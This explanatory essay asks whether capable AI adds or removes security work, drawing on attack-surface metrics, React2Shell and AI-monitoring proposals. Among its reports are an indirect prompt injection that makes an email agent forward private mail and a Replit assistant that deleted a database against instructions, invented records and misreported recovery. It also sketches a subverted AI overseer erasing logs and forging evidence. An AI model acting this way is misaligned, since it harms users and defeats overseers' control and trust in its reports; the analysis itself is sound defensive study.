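# Does more capable AI mean more or less security work?

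## What counts as attack surface and as security work

Computer security is the practice of stopping people from using software, data and machines in ways their owners do not want. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems find flaws in programs and write repairs for them, and attackers use the same skills to break in. AI systems are also software themselves, and companies connect them to mailboxes, source code and payment systems that need protection. Informed people disagree about whether more capable AI, meaning AI that can complete harder, longer and more varied tasks, leads to more security work or less. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use terms loosely, so this section starts with definitions.

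### Attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put something into it, take something out of it, or make it act. Michael Howard introduced the idea informally for the Windows operating system, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, turned it into something one can calculate. They count three kinds of thing:

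- entry and exit points, the pieces of code through which data comes in or goes out (the function in a web server that accepts a login, say)
- channels, the connections over which an attacker reaches that code, such as a network socket
- untrusted data items, meaning stored files, cookies or database records that the system reads or writes and that an outsider can reach too

An attacker can reach a program through untrusted data items without connecting to it, for example by changing a file that the program later reads.

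A plain count would mislead, because a function that runs with full administrator rights is worth far more to an attacker than one that runs with hardly any. Manadhata and colleagues therefore weight each item by the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of getting the access rights to use it. With $M$ for the entry and exit points, $C$ for the channels and $I$ for the untrusted data items, the attack surface comes out as three sums:

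$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{\text{damage}(m)}{\text{effort}(m)},\ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{\text{damage}(c)}{\text{effort}(c)},\ \sum_{d \in I} \frac{\text{damage}(d)}{\text{effort}(d)} \right\rangle$$

The numbers serve to compare similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of the same one. They are no absolute grade.

They also leave out the quality of the code. A system with a large attack surface may have fewer flaws than one with a small surface, but a larger surface lets an attacker exploit whatever flaws exist with less effort and do more damage. AI can change either the surface or the code quality without changing the other. For example, an AI program that removes bugs from a mail server improves the code but leaves the surface roughly the same, while an AI assistant that gains access to the mailbox enlarges the surface even if nobody has added a bug.

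### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The discovery of a flaw starts a series of jobs, done by different people, that ends when the patch is running on the last affected machine. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, sets out these jobs in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

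A late-2025 flaw in React, a library for building websites, is an example of the chain. Part of React runs on the website's server and turns incoming web requests into function calls. Without logging in, an attacker could send a request that made the server run the attacker's code while decoding the request. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum, on the usual severity scale. The dates below come from the timeline in React (2025).

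| Phase | Who does the work | The React flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and reporting | Finder | Lachlan Davidson reports it on 29 November |
| Validation and prioritisation | Software maker, sometimes a coordinator | Meta's security researchers confirm it on 30 November |
| Remediation | Software maker | The React team has a fix on 1 December and checks it with hosting companies |
| Public awareness | Finder, software maker, coordinator | React publishes the fix and the flaw on 3 December |
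| Deployment | Whoever runs the affected machines | Each site's operator has to upgrade, at a time of their own choosing |

The second row, which an earlier version of the CERT/CC list called triage, is checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious before anyone fixes it. This took Meta a day. Meta had one report to check, which was accurate, and the finder went on to help with the repair. Triage is quite different for a volunteer project with hundreds of reports in its inbox, many of them wrong.

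The public fix came quickly, four days after the report, but attackers also learned from its publication where to look. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes scanning and attempted break-ins within hours. Davidson's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a real public exploit began to circulate only after about 30 hours, so some of those early attempts may well have failed. The following week, CyberScoop's *Attacks pinned to critical React2Shell defect surge, surpass 50 confirmed victims* reported that half of the exposed vulnerable installations still lacked the patch, so their operators still had security work to do after the software maker had finished.

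By then React2Shell, as people called it, was a known flaw, or N-day, meaning a public vulnerability that attackers can still use wherever the fix hasn't been installed. Known flaws can stay useful to attackers for a long time. According to a November 2026 news item in Shadowserver's *Media Coverage*, more than 1,000 servers running GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, were open to ongoing attacks three weeks after the patch came out.

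A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Nobody can count those directly, so statistics use a narrower definition. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) includes only flaws that attackers used in real attacks before a patch was public. Google's analysts tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures exclude flaws that attackers are keeping in reserve and attacks that nobody noticed.

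### Agents, and why a planted sentence can steer one

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Tool access is permission to read data, run code, send messages or change other systems. The model still produces only text, but some of that text is a request in a fixed format, such as a request to fetch the latest emails. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

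Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise unread email, and one message, sent by an attacker, contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent forwards the mail. This example comes from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on its Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent obeys the attacker. In a direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the malicious text.

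Shi and colleagues write the attacked step as

$$y = M(\text{combine}(x_{user},\ d_{priv},\ x_{adv}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private data and $x_{adv}$ the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if the output $y$ contains a tool call, in the correct format, that sends $d_{priv}$ out. The attacker writes only $x_{adv}$ and does not know the private data beforehand.

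The problem comes from combining the three pieces. They reach the model as one run of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model computes a likely next token from the whole run. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model therefore has no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

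Older technology had a similar problem and solved it. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. A redesign that became standard in the 1980s gave the signals their own channel, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling into the receiver. Databases were also vulnerable, through SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command.

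A language model has no second channel of that sort. Developers can mark outside text as data, or train the model to give less weight to commands inside it, and both help. Shi and colleagues write that current models "do not perfectly distinguish" instructions from data, which is milder wording than David C's. The two descriptions are compatible, because training can give a model a strong tendency to ignore planted commands without guaranteeing that it always will. How often it fails has to be measured for each model.

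In Manadhata and colleagues' terms, connecting an agent to a mailbox makes the text of every incoming email an untrusted data item and every tool that can send something an exit point. According to David C, the worst-case damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is one reason security engineers want agents to follow least privilege, the rule that each program or person gets only the permissions its task needs.

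### A measure of security work

To say whether security work grows or shrinks, one needs a quantity to hold still. A simple one is

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

over some period, such as a year. Security work is then the effort, by people or machines, needed to keep expected losses from attacks below a fixed level.

A hypothetical firm faces 10,000 attempted attacks a year. One in 10,000 succeeds, and each success costs $200,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. If AI makes attacks cheaper and attempts rise to 50,000, the firm can keep its expected loss the same by reducing the chance of success to one in 50,000, reducing the damage per success to $40,000, or combining smaller reductions in both. Whatever effort that takes is additional security work. If the firm's own AI tools cut the chance of success to one in 100,000 at little cost, the expected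 loss falls to $100,000, and the firm can do less security work elsewhere.

That definition counts the effort needed, whether or not anyone spends it. A firm that dismisses its security staff spends less effort but needs just as much, and the shortfall later leads to losses.

Different kinds of security work affect different factors. Installing a patch lowers the chance of success, and taking permissions away from an agent lowers the damage. Attackers mostly decide the number of attempts, but they prefer easy and lucrative targets, so the three factors are not really independent. The formula is also crude because a real organisation has to add up many kinds of attack, and an average hides the rare disaster that may account for most of the loss. It is still good enough to show which factor an argument is about. Someone who points to a surge in attacks has made a claim only about the number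 of attempts. The React episode shows why that is incomplete, because after 3 December the same wave of attempts hit patched servers, where this exploit no longer worked, and unpatched ones, where it did.

### What "AI and security" can mean

"AI and security" can refer to three subjects. The first is the security of ordinary software, which can have flaws like React2Shell, and where both defenders and attackers use AI as a tool. The second is protecting AI systems from attackers, as with the poisoned email. The third is protecting other systems from the AI itself, when an agent does harm that no outsider asked for.

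Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* recounts a case of unprompted harm from 2025. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, made up thousands of records, and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. There was no attacker. (For such cases "attempts" in the formula has to mean occasions on which the agent could do harm.)

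NIST draws much the same lines. Its request for information focuses on what is new: attacks on the model through the data it processes, backdoors hidden in a model, and models that threaten other systems without having been tampered with. It sets aside flaws that agents share with other software and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that basic security principles still apply but need adapting.

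The subjects overlap in practice. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent uses the same permissions that the agent could misuse unprompted, so limiting those permissions guards against both. But progress in one subject can also add work in another. An agent that looks for flaws in a company's software needs access to the source code and perhaps to test servers. The agent may make the software safer, but it is also one more system for the company to protect and monitor. Evidence that AI is good at fixing bugs is therefore not enough to show whether security as a whole has become easier.

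Total security work can also grow while the work left to people shrinks. For example, a project that used to receive 100 flaw reports a month, each taking a person an hour to check, might now receive 1,000 from AI tools. If software can reliably handle 95 per cent of them, people have 50 left to check, so their load halves even though the total has grown tenfold. If software can handle only 80 per cent, people have 200 left and their load doubles. The amount of human work therefore depends a good deal on which jobs machines can take over. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that AI had advanced the automation of threat detection but that defenders did not yet use it widely for triage and repair.

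People hold three main views on whether more capable AI means more security work. One is that capability adds security work faster than it supplies automated defence, because more capable systems help attackers, write more code and receive more access. Another is that capable AI will largely solve security by finding and repairing flaws before attackers can use them. Guo and colleagues hold a third view, that attackers will probably gain more in the short term but defenders could later gain the advantage if they coordinate their efforts.

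## The view that capability adds security work faster than it removes it

Almost everyone agrees that a better model can find more bugs or notice more suspicious logins. The pessimistic view is that this help grows more slowly than the work that capability creates, because companies connect the better model to more of their systems and attackers get the same model or one close to it. *the dual use gap*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about AI skills useful for both attack and defence, expresses the fear that the gap "widens faster than our ability to distribute defense to everyone". A leading AI company can hire incident responders and use its best internal model, but a three-person start-up or a volunteer who maintains a program alone can't.

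### Five routes from capability to exposure

Better models get more access, write more software, help attackers, become worth stealing, and do more damage when something goes wrong.

As AI systems become more capable, they get more access because they can do more with it. To arrange a business trip, a model needs a mailbox, a calendar and a way to pay, none of which it needs to suggest wording for an email. It will also read web pages that strangers wrote. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, makes this point about AI companies' internal use of AI in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. He reports that security staff at these companies often picture AI systems that do engineering work as outsiders using a small, locked-down interface. He guesses that the systems will need the wide-ranging access that human insiders have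 to do the job.

The exposure can also grow faster than the list of connections. To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs somewhere to put text in and a tool that sends something out. An agent with three sources of outside text and two sending tools offers six such pairs, and doubling both numbers gives 24. (A single check on every outgoing message would cover all 24, so the count overstates the work for a careful designer.)

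More software means more flaws unless the number of flaws per line falls as fast as the amount of code grows. A team that ships three times as much code with half as many flaws per line ends up with 50 per cent more flaws. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier thinks that programs an AI writes on request for one user or company are generally full of vulnerabilities at present, because the models write insecure code and the people asking for it don't know what to look for. He adds that this may matter less than it sounds, because an outside attacker usually can't get a copy of a program written for one office, and has little time to attack a program that its user deletes the same day. But he expects many of these programs to stay on networks for years, and some of their code to end up in shared libraries where anyone can study it.

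AI helps attackers by letting people do things they don't understand. Schneier's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* (2026) recalls the seven members of the hacker group L0pht who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but their abilities had taken years to learn. Later, "script kiddies" ran attack tools that other people had written, and the number of possible attackers rose with the supply of tools. Schneier expects AI to raise that number much further. He adds that long training usually teaches professional norms along with the skill, and that someone who gets the ability from a machine learns neither.

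Easier attacks also expose systems that nobody has changed. *security complacency meets frontier ai the coming collapse* points out that an internet-connected alarm clock or a child's toy drone can get away with being insecure because hacking takes effort and there are more valuable targets. The attack-surface formula of Manadhata and colleagues divides by effort, so the attack surface grows when effort falls, even if every program stays the same.

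The more a model can do, the more valuable its weights, the numbers that training produces, are to a thief, and the more work it takes to protect them. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can run it without a company monitoring its use. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* includes Sella Nevo on why weights are so valuable to steal. Most of this work falls on the few companies that train leading models, since a firm that rents a model over the internet has no weights to guard. A thief could still use a stolen model to attack such a firm.

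Finally, capability raises the damage from a single failure. An attacker gains little by hijacking an agent that loses track after three steps. A comment on Shlegeris's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (2024) considers the hijacking of a competent agent with a security role. Spies prize system administrators' accounts because those accounts give access to everything else, and the commenter expects them to prize AI overseers for the same reason. In the commenter's hypothetical scenario, an attacker who subverted an overseer could gain further privileges, delete the traces from the logs and forge evidence against whoever noticed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #68: Remarkably Reasonable Reactions* (2024), adds that the threat may come from the AI systems in charge, with no outside attacker. Ordinary mistakes also become more damaging. The Replit assistant that deleted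 a production database could do so only because it had access to one.

### How exposure compounds

Suppose a firm has $n$ exposed points, and each has a chance $p$ of a breach in a given year, independently of the rest. The firm gets through the year unharmed only if every point holds, so

$$P(\text{at least one breach}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Situation | $p$ | $n$ | Chance of at least one breach | Expected number of breaches |
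|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 50 | 39% | 0.5 |
| Better model, twice the exposure | 0.5% | 100 | 39% | 0.5 |
| Better model, three times the exposure | 0.5% | 150 | 53% | 0.75 |
| Much better model, three times the exposure | 0.1% | 150 | 14% | 0.15 |

When $p$ is small, the formula is close to $1 - e^{-np}$, so the risk depends almost entirely on the product $np$. The risk rises when the number of points grows by a larger factor than the chance per point falls. A firm can therefore buy a model that is twice as hard to breach, connect it to three times as many things, and end up at greater risk. The last row shows the optimist's case, using the same formula.

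The 39 per cent chance of a breach assumes that the 50 points fail independently. They may instead all run the same software, and if one flaw opens either all of them or none, the chance of any breach falls to 1 per cent, but a breach reaches all 50. The expected number of breached points is 0.5 in both cases, but the firm with shared software has rare catastrophes instead of frequent small incidents. Agents built on the same model are likely to resemble that firm, because a planted instruction that works on one has a fair chance of working on the others.

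A single defence can also protect many points at once. In *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay for the Center for AI Safety, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman gives the example of computer worms such as Conficker, which spread by themselves from machine to machine. He says they are no longer prevalent largely because firewalls became part of personal computers and internet providers' networks.

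Attackers also choose where to strike. If 49 points have a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach and one has a 20 per cent chance, the firm's total risk is about 24 per cent. Lowering the weak point's chance to 0.1 per cent cuts the total to about 5 per cent without removing any points. The formula also treats any breach as a failure of the whole firm, which describes a badly divided system. If an attacker has to get through two independent barriers that each fail 1 per cent of the time, both fail together one time in 10,000. The calculation is a fair warning about adding connections carelessly, but it doesn't measure how much risk a particular firm runs.

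### Why defences are harder to test than capabilities

The comment under Shlegeris's essay disputes that AI systems can do the defensive research as well. It answers his proposals for having trusted AI systems monitor staff and manage their permissions, and argues that "Capabilities only have to work one way; security must work in every possible way." In the commenter's view, a company can set many AI researchers to work on a smarter model because at the end it can test whether the new model is smarter than the old one. If it sets them to design a new security architecture, it may get one that convinces its designers but fails against the first real attacker.

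*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about how security differs from ordinary reliability, uses numbers to show how random testing can miss security flaws. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input, or 8,000 binary digits, has $2^{8000}$ possible inputs, roughly $10^{2400}$. Suppose $10^{100}$ of them make the program do something its designer did not intend. Then only one input in $10^{2300}$ is bad. Random testing at a billion inputs per second would take around $10^{2291}$ seconds to hit one, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. The program will therefore pass every random test anyone runs, but an attacker who understands it may be able to construct a bad input directly.

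More realistic tests have a milder form of the same problem. If an agent resists 1,000 attacks drawn at random from a collection, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the attacks in that collection would succeed. An agent that faces 100,000 such attacks in a year might still fail about 300 times. The estimate also doesn't apply to kinds of attack the testers did not think of.

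The commenter also says that the first few thousand operating systems were insecure, as were the first few thousand encryption algorithms and programming languages, and that people learned this by watching them fail. AI companies that protect themselves with the first AI-run security systems would be testing early versions on themselves. Extra safeguards can also give attackers a way in. Some people have lost accounts because a thief took over their phone number and used the text-message code meant to protect them.

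I would be too quick, though, to conclude from this that automated defence research can't work.

Capabilities are harder to test than the comment suggests, since a model can do well on a benchmark and badly at the job the benchmark stands for. Defences are sometimes easier to test than it suggests, because a computer can check a proof that a program has a precisely stated property for every input. Testers can also use capable models as attackers, and a defence that withstands a strong attacker is more likely to be sound than one that has only withstood a weak attacker. These objections narrow the claim to cases where nobody can state precisely what "secure" means, as with an agent that reads ordinary English. In those cases, more automated research produces more candidate defences without an equally good way of telling which ones work.

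### Automation on the attacking side

Attackers can check their success more easily than defenders can, because they can see whether they got in. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025) argue that automation may shift the advantage to attackers. They write that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if a skilled human is better in other ways. They expect agents eventually to excel in all four.

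Their evidence comes from the summer of 2025. Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands during the attack. Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to explore networks, break in, choose which data to steal, set the ransom and write the extortion emails. A research team showed that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. The AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws to software makers, after submitting more than 1,000 of them in a few months.

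From this they infer that two old protections are failing. Defenders used to have some time to install a patch after a flaw became public, and withholding the details of a flaw used to keep most attackers from exploiting it. If agents can quickly work out an exploit from scraps of information, neither protection helps much. The essay adds that attackers already had the advantage.

The evidence supports the claim that AI agents are capable better than the claim that they add security work faster than they remove it. XBOW's reports went to people who could fix the flaws, so they show a skill that both attackers and defenders have. The criminal cases show that attackers can automate their work, but not how often the attacks succeed or whether total losses have risen. The essay's assessment of the agents also varies. It says they sometimes surpass elite human hackers, but a few lines later it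 says the most skilled people should keep an edge for now.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron also sketch how defence might develop. AI would first help people find flaws faster, and flaw-finding would then become an organised service that they call "VulnOps". Companies might later find and fix flaws as part of producing software, and eventually patch other firms' products without waiting for the maker. They call all of this speculation, including the attacks they fear. The essay gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't predict that defenders must lose.

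The economist Robin Hanson writes in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, that "Attack beats defense". He bases this on security experts telling him that holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and use than to patch. This evidence is second-hand, and it applies to systems that are already insecure. Hanson expects software firms to respond by rewriting their code to more secure designs, with help from AI.

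### What follows from capability and what from choice

Somebody has to connect an agent to a mailbox, however capable the agent is. Much of the rest of the argument also depends on what people do with AI.

| Route | What capability changes | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Wider permissions become useful | The owner grants them or doesn't |
| Software | Code becomes cheap to write | Someone puts it online, reviewed or not, and leaves it running |
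| Attackers | Attacks take less skill and time | Developers choose which models to release, and to whom |
| Theft | Weights become more valuable | The developer limits who can reach them and how many copies exist |
| Damage | A hijacked or mistaken agent can complete longer tasks | The owner sets what it may do without approval |

If a firm has never bought an AI product, more capable AI adds to its security work only by helping attackers. A firm that does use AI can upgrade to a better model without adding entry points if it leaves the permissions unchanged. Pessimists reply that people won't choose this, because the profit comes from the access. Shlegeris's guess about AI engineers implies the same. Another commenter on his 2024 essay, writing about permissions inside AI companies, notes that staff dislike changing how they work and may threaten to join a competitor if security slows them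 down.

Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety rests mostly on this kind of institutional failure. In 2017 anyone on the internet could get into a sensitive application at the credit-report company Equifax by typing "admin" as both the username and the password. Preventing that lapse did not require better AI. The US cybersecurity agency CISA often needs a subpoena to learn who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system, and most of the problems it detects remain unfixed at the end of the year. Newman grants that an ideal defender's system would have no vulnerabilities that even an ideal attacker could use, so progress could in principle favour defence. But he doubts whether millions of separate owners will adopt the improvements in time.

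The view is therefore a forecast about several rates, and growth in the attack surface is only one of them. If a firm's exposed points increase by 40 per cent a year, the chance of a breach at each has to fall by about 29 per cent a year for expected losses to stay level. If the damage per breach also rises by 20 per cent a year, the required fall is about 40 per cent. Evidence that agents are getting more permissions covers only the growth in exposed points, and evidence that models are getting better at resisting attacks covers only part of the change in the chance of a breach. Experts disagree even over whether AI's net effect on cybersecurity will be positive or negative, according to Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #1*, in which Newman introduces a panel discussion that he and Carey Nachenberg held with security specialists.

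The yearly calculation, with its fixed breach rate of 1 per cent for every exposed point, also leaves out that repairs last. As Schneier observes in his essay on instant software, once a defender has found a flaw and installed the patch, attackers can never use that flaw there again. How much this helps depends on whether people and machines remove old flaws faster than they write new ones. Patching helps much less with an agent that follows planted instructions, because there may be no single faulty line of code to repair.

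## The view that capable AI will make security easier

A lot of security work never gets done because nobody has time for it. Most companies know that they should install patches promptly, read their logs and remove permissions that staff no longer need, but many don't. Optimists about AI argue that if capable AI greatly reduces the labour this work takes, defenders can catch up on years of neglected jobs and adopt precautions that no organisation could have staffed before.

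Incident records fit this diagnosis fairly well. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in which 88 per cent of incidents in large organisations began with an attack on an application open to the internet, an attack on a remote service, phishing, or the misuse of a valid account. Phishing and account misuse often need no software flaw. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says that AI has exposed gaps left by "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections" (technical debt is upkeep that people have put off). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the tools and standards to protect the country already exist.

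If the tools exist and people don't use them, the cause may be a shortage of labour, money, authority or interest. Cheap AI helps much more with a shortage of labour than with the others.

### Four precautions that cheap labour would allow

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Buck Shlegeris looks for policies that would improve security but need too much labour, or too many trusted guards, for an organisation staffed only by people. He sets aside finding and fixing software flaws, which is what most people who expect AI to help defenders have in mind. He considers a company that trains leading AI models and fears that an insider will steal them. Outsiders matter too, because most of them have to impersonate an insider first.

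One such policy is to review every action. Suppose an engineer types a command that copies a very large file to an outside server. Before the command runs, an AI reads it along with what the engineer was doing at the time. If the command looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts a colleague. If it looks only a little odd, the AI lets it run and marks it for later review without telling the engineer. Some companies already require a second person to approve dangerous actions, but people can't check every action this way.

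For example, suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each run 200 commands a day. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per command, the company needs more than 200 full-time reviewers to check them all. An AI could read all 200,000 commands, but if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, people still have to check 200 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, that is work for about four people. If the AI wrongly flags only one in 10,000, half of one person's time is enough. Whether the company can afford to review every command therefore depends heavily on the model's accuracy.

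It also depends on what the company records, because an AI can't review activity that was never recorded. A commenter on the essay with experience of managing permissions points out that many organisations don't monitor DNS traffic, the lookups that turn web addresses into machine addresses, because the logs are so large. Monitoring software on individual machines leaves out some events to avoid slowing the machine or filling the database. An engineer who knows the company watches the usual command line can do the same things from ipython, an interactive window for the Python programming language.

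Shlegeris's next proposal, "trust displacement", is for a company to take dangerous powers away from people and give them to an AI. A system administrator can normally read or delete almost anything. Under this policy, the administrator would instead ask the AI in plain English to, say, restart a server. Someone who writes the exact command can hide something harmful in its details, and a reviewer may miss it. That should be harder with an English request, since the AI writes the command itself.

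Some organisations have a simpler version of this, a program that offers staff a fixed menu of approved actions. The same commenter says setting one up requires engineers who know the system very well, so companies do it only for especially sensitive actions. AI could make these menus cheaper to build.

The drawback of trust displacement is that the AI now holds the administrator's powers, which makes it the organization's best target for an attacker. In a hypothetical from the comment about subverted overseers, which the pessimists' case drew on, an employee tells the AI that foreign agents have taken control of the company's board. The employee asks for help sending the model weights to a "trustworthy government agency" before the board demands a copy. A competent, well-meaning AI might still believe the story.

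The third mechanism is writing detailed permissions. SELinux, a set of tools for Linux, lets an administrator specify precisely what each program may do. To run a single script under such tight rules, someone might have to write 100 lines of permissions, watch the script fail, work out which permission is missing, and try again. According to Shlegeris, almost nobody outside the military puts up with this, and people in industry who use anything of the kind tend to choose AppArmor, which is easier to set up but generally considered weaker by experts. An AI could write and test these permissions very quickly.

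Official advice also supports this view. ASD (2026), guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency, suggests using AI to find permissions that are excessive or have built up over time, and accounts that no longer have an owner. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies as co-authors. The guidance also warns that an AI tool with too much access creates new attack paths.

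But recording the permissions people use today is easier than redesigning their work so that they need fewer. Suppose an analyst downloads the whole customer database every morning to count new orders. A list of the permissions the analyst uses would include access to the whole database, but a better arrangement would supply only the count. The commenter on permission management considers this sort of redesign extremely powerful but difficult, because it changes how people do their jobs and they resist it. The commenter adds that people may give up their permissions willingly if asking the AI is quicker than doing the task by hand.

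Finally, AI could investigate every alert. When a server contacts an unfamiliar address at night, someone has to find out which program made the connection, read the relevant code and decide whether there is an innocent reason. Security teams have time for only some of these cases, and Shlegeris expects cheap AI to let them investigate far more. A suspicious program could try to manipulate the investigating AI through text it chose. Shlegeris thinks the AI may not need to see that text to investigate odd network connections, so the company could remove it first.

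A wrong answer costs more here than in command review if the AI closes a real alert and no person ever looks at it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, advises companies to approach that step slowly, as Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* reports. They should start with scans that can't change anything, go on to advice on proposed code changes and then to sorting live alerts, and only then let agents close narrowly defined false alarms. Brockman also thinks that AI may shift the economics of security towards defenders. (His company sells the agents.)

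### How far to trust the guard

Shlegeris writes that he is "very unsure" whether his proposals would radically reduce security risk overall. He is more confident that a company whose AI understands its networks very well should be able to drastically reduce the risk that insiders steal large amounts of data. He also assumes that the guarding AIs are "trusted", meaning that they aren't deliberately trying to defeat the security measures. If a company can't assume that, he would add other precautions, mostly sting operations that test how the AI behaves.

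An honest AI can still fall for a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to drop its rules. Shlegeris answers that a spy inside a company can't keep trying. Suppose one jailbreak in 100 works and the company catches and fires anyone whose attempt fails. The spy then has a 1 per cent chance of success, while someone who could make 100 attempts unnoticed would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good argument about employees, but it is weaker for an outsider with a stolen password, who loses only that account when the company notices. As Shlegeris admits, spies can also go home and look for jailbreak ideas in publicly available models.

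Another commenter asks whether any AI could be both capable enough for the job and safe enough to deploy widely. In 2024 the worry was partly that models weren't capable enough, and one reply under the essay predicted that they would "break things all the time when nobody was even trying to fool them". In 2026 capability is less of a problem than it was, but safety is more of one. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems during security tests. In most cases they needed only simple methods, such as reusing exposed credentials.

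After those incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, called for real-time oversight and said that detection after the fact "will not be enough". Reviewing each command before it runs is one form of real-time oversight. Shlegeris notes that his methods apply just as well when the suspect is an AI, so a company could have a trusted model check the commands of a stronger, untrusted one. This works only if the trusted model can recognise what the stronger one is doing.

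Better models would weaken some of the objections much more than others:

| Objection | What better models change | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| The AI blocks honest work and misses real theft | Fewer errors of both kinds | Some errors, which a determined attacker will look for |
| The logs are missing | AI can find unmonitored machines and help to set up recording | The cost of storage, and actions that leave no record |
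| Staff resist tighter permissions | Asking the AI becomes quicker than working by hand | Someone with authority still has to remove the old permissions |
| The guarding AI is the best target | The AI may see through more tricks | Its powers, which grow as people rely on it more |
| An able model may not be safe to trust | Little, and sabotage by an abler model is harder to spot | The need for separate evidence about how the model behaves |

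### The defender's home advantage

Defenders also control the systems they protect. They can take a server off the internet, decide which machines may talk to each other and keep records wherever they like, whereas an attacker has to work with whatever is there. The NCSC calls this the ability to "shape the battlefield", as quoted on the wiki page *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), announces a post written with the NCSC that describes three uses of AI for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. AISI writes of helping defenders "retain" an advantage, which assumes they have one now.

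The arithmetic that makes exposure compound can also work against an intruder. Someone who has broken into a network usually has several steps to take before reaching anything valuable. If there are $k$ steps and the defender has a chance $q$ of noticing each one, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{intruder stays unnoticed}) = (1-q)^k$$

An intruder who must take ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of detection, goes unnoticed 60 per cent of the time. If AI monitoring raises the chance of detection at each step to 20 per cent, the intruder goes unnoticed only 11 per cent of the time. But at that higher rate, an intruder with a stolen password who needs only two steps still goes unnoticed 64 per cent of the time. Detection also helps only if someone responds before the intruder has finished.

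The most demanding British test hardly measured this advantage. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke through it in every completed run. Haigh of the NCSC says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, which gives organisations without such a team less reason to feel reassured.

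Defenders may have better tools as well. The security consultancy NCC Group argues in its *International AI Safety Report* that defenders can use the most capable models more easily, because attackers have to take great care to hide what they are doing. How long this advantage lasts depends on how soon attackers can run comparable models on their own computers, where AI companies can't monitor them. In his essay on instant software, Schneier expects monitoring by AI companies to matter less and less for this reason.

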